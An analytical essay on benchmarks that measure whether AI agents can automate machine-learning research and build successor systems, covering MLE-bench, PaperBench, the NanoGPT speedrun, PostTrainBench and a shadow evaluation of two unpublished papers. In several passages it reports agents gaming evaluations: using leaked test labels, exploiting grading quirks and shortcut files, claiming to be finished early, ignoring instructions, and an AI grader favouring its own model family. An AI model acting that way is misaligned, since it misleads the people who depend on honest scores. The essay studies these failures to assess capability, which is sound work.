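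The table leaves out the leaderboard's highest entry, 77.8% in February 2026, because its developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked test labels. According to OpenAI, at least four of the 75 competitions leak the answers in files the agent can read. Leaks in those four could add about five points to a score.

ScienceFlow's results suggest that the benchmark is close to saturation for this kind of agent. It averaged a 70.2% medal rate over three runs, or 158 medals in 225 attempts. All of these came from 54 competitions, where it could have won at most 162, so it almost always succeeded in those 54 and never in the other 21. More attempts would therefore do little for ScienceFlow. They helped o1-preview a great deal in 2024 because its success was partly luck, and its medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each competition.

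Some of those 21 competitions may be too hard. Others may be faulty, since OpenAI lists one with a badly prepared test set and three in which the top score is barely better than the median. The highest score an agent can get without cheating is therefore probably somewhat below 100%, and differences between the best agents will be less informative as their scores approach that limit.

Medals are also a noisy measure. *MLE-World* (2026) tested agents on 17 competitions, and 17 of the 31 gold medals came from one competition. One agent won gold twice as often as another but ranked lower on average and submitted fewer valid solutions.

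Evidence is mixed on whether the skill carries over to other work. Pro² Agent also did well on PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train small language models. But *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two other harnesses from the leaderboard on medical-imaging challenges, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The harnesses used models such as GPT-5, so newer agents might do better. Still, an agent that beats most amateurs at standard prediction problems may lack the specialised knowledge that a harder field requires.

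### Experts and agents against the clock

RE-Bench comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. It compares agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems, with time limits and automatic grading.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also from METR, reports that each human expert had eight hours to get the best score possible. To turn six of the problems into pass-or-fail tasks, it set the pass mark at the average score of the experts who spent between seven and nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, so this mark may overstate what people achieve unaided.

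Agents outscored the experts under short time limits but fell behind under longer ones. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of research replication, found the same pattern when it compared OpenAI's o1 with people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. The model led at first, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. The people's scores rose slowly in the early hours, perhaps because they were reading the paper. GPT-4o's results on MLE-bench also fit this pattern. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and extending the limit from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

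A designer could therefore make either the agents or the people win just by choosing the time limit. A short limit favours whoever produces working code fastest. Building a successor takes weeks or months, so results at the longest limits are the most relevant, but they are also the most expensive to get.

Recent agents make better use of long time limits. *OWE-Bench* (2026) varied the time limit on 26 engineering tasks, not just machine-learning ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.1% with 1/128 of the full time, 27.6% with 1/8 and 44.2% with all of it. Its score rose by about five points with each doubling of the time, with no sign of a plateau. The experiment compared agents only with one another, so it doesn't show at what time limit people would now overtake them.

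### Speeding up one training program

Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The company reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

This is a large improvement in less than a year, on a task that is part of the real work of building AI systems. If the faster program trains an equally good model, the speed-up also directly measures the computing time saved.

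The human figure is the time a skilled engineer needs to make the program 4 times faster. Matching Mythos Preview's 52 times might take a person a week, or they might never get there, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview is 13 times as good as a skilled engineer. The program also seems to have started with a lot of obvious waste, since someone can make it 4 times faster in a working day. A laboratory's production code presumably has less, because engineers have already spent months tuning it.

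Even a real speed-up of 52 times affects only the part of a project that the program takes up. Suppose that training runs account for a share $p$ of a project's total time, and that somebody makes them $s$ times faster. If nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.3$, a training program that runs 4 times faster makes the project 1.29 times faster, and one that runs 52 times faster makes it 1.42 times faster. Most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings, and no speed-up of this program alone could make the project more than 1.43 times faster. A laboratory could gain more by using the saved computing time for larger models or additional experiments, so the formula understates the value of faster training when compute is the main constraint.

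The gain may also be limited to the test program. A single speed-up figure doesn't show whether the agent found a general technique, such as a better way to keep a GPU busy, or fixed a mistake specific to that program.

### How agents arrive at their scores

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do during a task as well as the result. Seven models attempted each of 36 tasks three times, for a total of 756 runs, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Only seven of the tasks involve developing models. Fifteen involve making computing systems more efficient, ten are puzzles, and four require fast GPU code written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Each task starts from a correct but deliberately poor solution, and the grader scores the agent's improvement from 0 to 1 by comparing it with an expert's solution.

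All the models ran in the same harness, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 0.739. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged the three attempts, but 0.122 when they took the best attempt. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less reliably. Anyone who can run an agent several times and check the results will therefore see less difference between models than the averages suggest.

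Li and colleagues also calculated three scores from the logs, without using an AI judge. An agent scores high on solution framing if it finds a strong approach early, on execution if its changes run correctly, and on feedback control if it keeps its best results and recovers from setbacks.

All seven models scored well on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967. Solution framing scores ranged from 0.473 to 0.612, and feedback control scores from 0.772 to 0.928. Feedback control was weakest on the model-development tasks, at 0.743, where the agents almost always produced working code but often failed to keep their improvements. This is discouraging for building successor systems, because a long project of that kind consists largely of deciding which changes to keep.

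Two models can also get similar scores in very different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.652 and 0.663. Gemini's first evaluated version already had 83.7% of its best score, and later versions improved little. GPT-5.5 started at 45.3% of its best score and kept improving. One would expect GPT-5.5's way of working to be more useful on a project lasting weeks, but the final scores hardly differ.

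These process scores also have limits. "Solution framing" measures how quickly the grader's score rises, not whether an agent can choose a worthwhile research question. Gemini scored high on feedback control, but it averaged only 2.5 evaluated versions per run, so it had few setbacks to recover from.

To find out whether agents learn from experience, Li and colleagues interrupted runs near the midpoint and restarted the agent with its current solution but without its history, notes or code comments. They then compared its next solution with the one it produced when it kept all three. Six of the seven models did better when they kept them. The gain ranged from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models.

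Lessons from one task helped less reliably on other tasks. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from a task it had done well, then used it on other tasks of the same type. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, largely because it stopped submitting solutions that scored zero, while Gemini's fell by 0.017. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching technique, which saves time when inputs repeat, to a problem whose inputs mostly didn't repeat.

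*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) found a larger benefit on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions. Its system won medals in 40.9% of them on a single pass without prior experience, and in 77.3% over a longer campaign in which it accumulated skills. Some of that gain may have come from having more chances to win.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the harness of a weaker model, LongCat-2.0. This counts as building a successor in the broad sense that includes better harnesses. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the new harness and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, but it showed no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

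Finally, to assess originality, the researchers had Opus 4.8 sort the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all, into eight categories. The largest category, with 111 solutions, was combinations of established techniques. Only three solutions still counted as novel after people reviewed the candidates. Another 16 exploited quirks of the evaluation. One of the three novel solutions, from Kimi-K2.7-Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving. Its components were familiar, but using them this way was not standard for the task.

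The figure of three in 252 may be slightly low, because people checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, so any novel solutions it missed were not counted. A comparable human figure would make the result easier to interpret, since most good human engineering also combines known techniques. A fixed target and a limit of a few hours give people and agents little reason to try something new. Still, Li and colleagues' description of current agents as "engineering optimizers" rather than autonomous researchers fits their evidence well.

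### What the scores leave out

Engineering tasks measure implementation, debugging and quick improvement on a given metric. Agents are now good at all of these, but the tasks don't test whether they can choose the metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that Kaggle competitions have clear problem statements and clean data, whereas real AI research may lack even a clear problem. A laboratory that wants a "more helpful" model has to decide what counts as helpful before anyone can optimize for it, and a bad choice can waste the whole project.

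Machine-learning engineering tasks also give agents feedback on an unrealistic number of attempts. MARS, one of the agents that Chen and colleagues compare with their own, typically tries more than 70 versions of its program on a challenging competition. A laboratory could not try 70 versions of a frontier training run, so it has to use small experiments to choose which version to run at full scale.

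In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that proposed 15 changes at a time and had a language model pick the one to run. In one version, the model picked after small pilot experiments. They used 20 machine-learning tasks with a 24-hour limit and scored results on a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the best published result. Picking at random averaged 0.684, and picking after pilot experiments averaged 0.729. Running all 15 changes, without counting the extra time, and keeping the one with the best validation score averaged 0.748.

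The language model captured about 70% of the possible gain from better choices, which is encouraging for automated research. But the possible gain was small, because a bad choice in a 24-hour task wastes at most a few hours before the agent can try something else. In a training run that lasts weeks, a bad choice wastes far more time, and a pilot experiment on a small model may favor the wrong choice.

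Most Kaggle competitions also produce nothing that later AI systems use. For example, an excellent classifier of whale calls doesn't help the next agent that has to build one.

### Is engineering most of the job?

One reply to these criticisms is that AI research consists largely of engineering. Chan and colleagues chose their competitions to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at frontier laboratories, such as preparing datasets, looking after long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. If agents take over this work, researchers can test many more of their own ideas, and AI development speeds up even if the agents contribute no good ideas themselves.

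I think this reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on how much of the work is engineering. The formula for the training program applies here too. If engineering takes up 80% of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster. If engineering takes up 50%, the project becomes about 1.8 times faster. The rest of the time goes into making decisions and waiting for experiments to finish, and engineering benchmarks don't measure that share.

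Chan and colleagues (2024) expected that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The best agents now win medals in about 70% of the competitions, and there is some early evidence against a strong reading of that prediction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This suggests that agents can be much better at engineering than at research judgement, though two cases can't settle the matter, and the agents tested were not the ones with the top MLE-bench scores.

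That gap supports forecasters who expect a slow acceleration more than it supports an operator who relies on a mild optimizer being too weak to build a successor. An agent with poor research judgement can still follow a published recipe, because doing so is mostly engineering.

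## What do research replication and open research questions show?

Replication tests measure how well an agent can follow a published method, starting from a paper or from its code. Newer tests give the agent only a research question, and it must find a method itself. Agents now do very well when they start from working code, but much worse when they start from a question.

### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

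OpenAI built *PaperBench* from 20 papers selected for special presentation at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code for its experiments. It may search the web but may not open the original authors' code. It submits a repository with one script that should rerun all the experiments. The evaluators run that script on a clean machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

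Each paper has its own grading rubric, which the OpenAI team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree whose top requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions, branches into narrower ones. The tree ends in "leaves" that a grader can pass or fail, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Depending on the leaf, the grader checks whether the code is correct, whether the script ran an experiment, or whether the result matches the paper. Every item has a weight, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the items below it.

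Suppose a paper makes two contributions: a new training method, with weight 3, and a comparison with an older method, with weight 1.

| Leaf | Weight in its branch | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is correct | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| The experiment ran | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| The result matches the paper | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Branch score | | 2/4 = 50% | 1/4 = 25% |

$$\text{Replication score} = \frac{3 \times 50\% + 1 \times 25\%}{4} \approx 44\%$$

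This agent scores 44% without reproducing any results. Partial credit lets evaluators see gradual progress, but it also means the score doesn't measure the share of a paper's findings that the agent confirmed.

In the first results, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 13.2%, while the other four models stayed below 10%. Most of the models stopped long before their 12 hours were up, claiming that they had finished or were stuck. When the OpenAI team prevented the models from stopping early and told them to work piece by piece, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, the human experts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, against 26.6% for o1. The agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that many submissions skipped the heavier experiments.

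Those models are long out of date. Another replication benchmark shows how fast scores of this kind can change.

### Running code that somebody else wrote

*CORE-Bench* (2024) is easier because it supplies the original code and data. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. At the hardest of three levels, the agent gets no instructions for running the code beyond a general description of the project.

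In 2024, an agent that the benchmark's designers wrote for these tasks solved 60% of them at the easiest level. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% at the hardest level and GPT-5 solved 26.7%, both using the designers' harness, CORE-Agent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark, and each of the next four agents had solved all but one (97.4%). Top agents also scored close to full marks on 19 further tasks, most from physics, engineering and economics.

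Much of this apparent progress came from better harnesses. On the corrected version, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 solved all of them. GPT-5 solved 84.6% in Codex CLI and 26.7% in CORE-Agent. The two GPT-5 scores come from different versions of the benchmark, but the corrections are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so anyone who judged GPT-5 by its CORE-Agent score would have badly underestimated it.

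The high-scoring agents also exposed faults in the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file that the original researchers had left in the folder. Weaker agents rarely got far enough to encounter these problems. The choice of papers also makes the benchmark easier. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that they all come from Code Ocean, a site for runnable research code, which favours projects that already reproduce. In some fields, more than half of published results fail to reproduce even with the original code and data.

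For building successors, the agents' ability to judge their own work may matter more than their accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Somebody else needs to check such an agent's results, which is practical for a 20-minute task but much less so for a training run.

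AI agents already help people replicate research. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people working with an agent reproduced results in less than half the time taken by people working alone. The true gain is probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before they finished.

### Re-creating improvements to a training program

The replication test closest to building a successor uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in the shortest time. Contestants must train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error on one machine with eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 in a series of 21 records. Each record has its own training program and a description of what changed.

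Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. The agent starts from one record's program and tries to match the speed of the next. It may get a hint in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the new program), a description in words, or a short imitation of a research paper. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

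$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{old}}$ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{\text{new}}$ is the training time of the next human record, and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's training time. If the old record is 10 minutes, the next human record is 8 minutes and the agent reaches 9 minutes, the agent has recovered half of the human speedup.

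Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with the pseudocode hint and 46% with all three hints. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build on its own work, with all the hints available. It recovered about 60% of the speed-up on the first step. On the second, it recovered about 20% when it started from its own program, compared with 60% when it started from the human record. By the third step it recovered nothing. This is direct evidence that a system's performance on separate steps can overstate its ability to complete a chain of them, as recursive self-improvement requires.

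The agents are from early 2025, and o3-mini is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. Newer agents have done better on the same program with a different task. Kirgis and colleagues list a May 2026 experiment in which the company Prime Intellect had agents search many NanoGPT training configurations, and the agents beat the company's human baseline. But recent models can still fail to improve on a strong record. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, so the experimenters gave them an older program that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 did best of the three models.

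### What the agent doesn't have to find out

A replication task gives the agent a research question, a method, and the knowledge that the method works. If the agent's version of a published experiment fails, it can be fairly sure that the fault lies in its own code and keep debugging. When an original idea fails, the fault may lie in the code or in the idea, so the researcher has to decide when to give up, at the risk of abandoning a good idea or wasting weeks on a bad one. Replication gives almost no practice at this decision.

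The speedrun tasks without hints don't tell the agent which method to use, so they partly measure how much being told the method helps. o3-mini recovered more than twice as much of the speedup with the best hints as without any. Even without hints, the agent knew that a faster program was possible and had a good program to start from and a single number to improve. Zhao and colleagues call reproduction a necessary but not sufficient skill for an autonomous research agent.

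### Memorised answers and AI graders

An agent may also find the answer online or have memorised it during training, because the original code for almost every paper in *PaperBench* is public. The OpenAI team searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites, found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero, but such a search cannot detect memorised code. The team thought that memorisation mostly did not affect the models of early 2025 because the papers were so recent, but that reasoning applies less to each new model. The speedrun records are public too, although o3-mini and R1 did too badly for memorisation to have helped them much.

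Memorised answers make an agent's score a less reliable guide to how it will handle next year's papers. They matter little to the operator of a mild optimizer, because an agent that remembers how to train a strong model can still train one.

Graders add a second source of error. Grading one *PaperBench* attempt takes a human expert tens of hours, so OpenAI uses a language model, which costs about $66 per attempt. The model disagreed with human graders on about one leaf in six. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a consistent bias still shifts the score. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for physics research, a reviewer based on Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the benchmark's first reviewer on almost all pass-or-fail decisions for GPT-6 Astra's attempts, but was more lenient towards models of its own family.

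AI graders agree less when the question is more open. *rTaste* (2026) used two models to assess whether 415 proposed experiments were distinct from existing work. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 387 as distinct and GPT-6.1 Sol 298. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, compared its assessments with those of scientists whose papers AI agents had tried to extend. Its assessments matched the scientists' on 80% of the major weaknesses they raised, but on only 69% of their points about scientific quality and impact, with wide margins of error. A test of original research therefore still needs human experts, preferably ones who know the question well.

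### Two unpublished research questions

In the most detailed test of this kind, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers. They call the method a shadow evaluation. The original authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The first paper's question was whether a language model's "personas" (its stable patterns of behaviour) can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The second paper's goal was an alarm that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

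The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional GPU credit and full web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the harness, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research.

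The agents completed all the engineering, but their papers did badly. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced literature reviews that impressed the authors. Their engineering success surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular-data paper |
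|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs and identified five failure modes, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The first was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. Both agents began with reasonable hypotheses, close to the team's own early ideas, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The agent on the personas question had planned to spend about two days exploring three methods. It saw some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

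The second was that the agents responded uncreatively to criticism. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents answered by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, one of the authors who reviewed the work, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

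The agents also didn't backtrack effectively. The agent on the tabular-data question had rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper claiming that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

The agents also kept poor track of their resources. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which was enough to have them rejected without review.

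Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

#### How far the result reaches

A poor harness could have caused some of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same failures. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper. But it found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

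Some experts still think a harness with tighter constraints would solve part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a report by Nature. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to improve their harness by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier trial runs and asking it to prevent the same failures. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to help. This was an attempt by an AI system to build a better version of an agent, and it failed for much the same reasons as the research.

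Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and each had already answered the question in another way, so they may have been harsher than usual. The AI reviewers agreed with the human reviewers, but neither paper was good, so this agreement doesn't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work or reject everything. Several members of the core team also acknowledge that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

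The experiment also lacks a human comparison under the same conditions. The original papers took far longer to produce, and few researchers could write a NeurIPS paper in six days starting from only a research question. But the Opus 4.8 agents finished with time and money left over, and the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices, so a longer deadline alone would probably not have changed the outcome.

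Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Related work with newer models has been similarly discouraging. In *Into the Unknown*, nine agents wrote 135 papers meant to extend existing research. None met all of the benchmark's conditions, and 114 failed its integrity check. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a new test by the research organisation Epoch AI.

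### Why acceptance by peer reviewers is weak evidence

Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote each paper. Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

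Blind review removes the suspicion that reviewers are biased against AI, but it is a noisy measure. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers also have only a few hours for each paper, and the conference doesn't expect them to check every line.

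The noise matters more when papers are easy to produce. If each of a system's papers has a one-in-five chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 49% with three submissions and about 99% with 20. Sakana disclosed how many papers it had sent, but a developer that reported only its successes could make a poor system look like a competent researcher. Acceptance rates would be much more informative than successes alone, provided the developer reported every attempt.

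Workshops also have a lower bar than main conferences, and AI-written papers still tend to meet only the lower one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two AI models review five papers by agents that chose their own questions. Gemini 4 Argon considered all five good enough for a workshop, but neither reviewer clearly recommended any of them for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are unreliable, as their other disagreements show, but this pattern matches the human reviews of competent work that lacked a strong idea.

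### Does a successor need new ideas?

Replication scores and shadow evaluations point in different directions, so their importance for successor-building depends on how much originality the job takes.

One view is that competent use of known methods is enough to build a better model. A builder can use more chips, cleaner data and many small adjustments, and measure the effect of each. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined numbers. Conferences also require new results and a clear paper, whereas a laboratory would use an unoriginal and badly explained trick if it improved the next model.

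The opposing view is that a leading laboratory already uses the good methods it knows about, so an agent that can only apply those methods will match the laboratory's current system and then stop, unless somebody gives it more compute or a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues add that many forecasts of self-improvement assume researchers will hand entire projects to agents, which is what their experiment tested. The agents' worst habits, such as trusting tiny datasets and sticking with a failed approach, would also harm the work of a laboratory that never published anything.

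The history of the NanoGPT speedrun supports both sides. One record came from Muon, a training optimizer that people invented for the competition and that later proved useful for training much larger models. An agent restricted to known methods would not have found it. But the inventors were trying to improve a single number on a small model, so an important new idea can come from a narrow task with automatic scoring.

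How much originality an agent needs to build a more capable system also depends on which system it has to beat. To build something better than the best existing AI system with the same resources, it probably needs new methods, at least eventually. A weak agent that only has to beat itself can follow a published recipe, so the operator of a mild optimizer can learn more from replication scores than from results on open research questions. Current agents that start from working code have replication scores close to 100%.

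## Can agents improve a model's training from end to end?

An agent that replicates a paper carries out someone else's plan. To build a successor, it also has to make the plan. It must choose the data, write the training code, divide the chips between trial runs and the main run, and decide which of its models to submit. Three studies from 2026 left these decisions to agents and scored the finished systems. Agents had to build a small model that does well on one exam in the first study, a general assistant in the second, and a working version of each layer in the construction of an AI agent in the third.

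### One small model, one exam, ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the name of a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The agent starts afresh for each of the 28 pairings of four base models with seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. The agent gets no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model. If an AI judge flags a run for cheating, that run gets the untrained model's score.

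In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach the base model Gemma-3-4B to program. In a first check, the model solved none of 20 problems. The agent wrote a filter to keep test problems out of its data and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit nearly six hours later. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round with up to 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent used standard training methods throughout, and its biggest mistake was planning its time poorly.

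| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Official instruction-tuned versions of the same models | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenCode | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 20.2% |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9% |
| Base models | 7.5% |

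The ranking of the top agents is uncertain, because scores varied by about two points between repeated runs. The improvement over time is clearer. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score about six months later. All of these agents are older than the ones in the two later studies.

#### What the 23.2% consists of

The average gives each benchmark $i$ a weight that depends on how much official post-training improves it:

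$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the official version's score and $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base model's. These weights have a convenient consequence. If one subtracts the base score from the agent's average and divides by the distance between the base and official averages, the result is the mean share of the gap that the agent closed:

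$$\frac{23.2 - 7.5}{51.1 - 7.5} \approx 36\%$$

Results varied widely around that mean. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap in function calling, 61% in science and only 9% in creative writing. The science figure is misleading. The base models scored 8.5% on multiple-choice questions where random guessing would give 25%, mostly because they didn't answer in the required format. After the agent's training they scored 25.5%, about the same as guessing, so they may have learned no science.

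A control experiment suggests that this happened on most of the benchmarks. Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the base models' prompts, without any training, which raised the average score to 18.1%. Outside function calling, the models that Opus 4.6 trained did about as well as this control, scoring slightly higher on two benchmarks and lower on the other four. Rank and colleagues estimate that an agent could probably reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting close to 50% would take something harder, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's outputs.

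All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude models added reinforcement learning, which is harder, and they always used it as a second stage. A separate benchmark, *Agent² RL-Bench* (Wanyi Chen, Xiao Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can engineer reinforcement learning for models that are themselves agents.

#### An unequal comparison

The official versions are a poor measure of what human engineers could do with the same task. The comparison makes the agents look worse than they are because companies spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training and their expert teams repeat the process many times, while each agent had ten GPU-hours and one session. It also favors the agents in one way, since a company needs one model that can chat, program, reason and refuse harmful requests, while an agent only has to prepare its model for one benchmark.

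With a narrow target, agents sometimes beat the official version of a model despite the difference in compute. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's release. On the same benchmark, an agent trained the base model SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official version. Rank and colleagues also report that an agent-trained Gemma scored 33% in science, against 31% for Google's version. They call that gain substantial, but on a test of 448 questions, a two-point difference could easily be luck, especially in a result picked from many runs.

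A fairer comparison would give human engineers the same ten hours, GPU and named benchmark. Without it, the scores can't show whether the agents are better or worse than people at this job.

Epoch AI, which charts the public leaderboard, describes the score as a measure of "broad post-training competence". The score covers 28 pairs of models and benchmarks, but the agents train a specialist for each pair, so they never have to improve a model's mathematics without damaging its writing. Balancing abilities in this way takes up much of a laboratory's post-training work.

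### Six days to build a general assistant

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents this broader job. All ten started from the same base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters. Each had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. The researchers told the agents to train the strongest model possible, without naming a benchmark, and warned them that hidden tests and human judges would evaluate the result.

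The agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, so they also had problems that don't arise in a ten-hour test on one chip. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited in the queue for more than 30 hours. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors, then gave up on the standard training software and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. Step 5 Preview could not submit its best model because it had cancelled the job that produced it, and the rules accepted only models from completed jobs. Every agent had trouble with the base model, which couldn't end its answers because nobody had trained the token that marks the end of an answer.

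All ten agents produced a working assistant, and their recipes were similar. They used supervised fine-tuning on public collections of good answers, and six then trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

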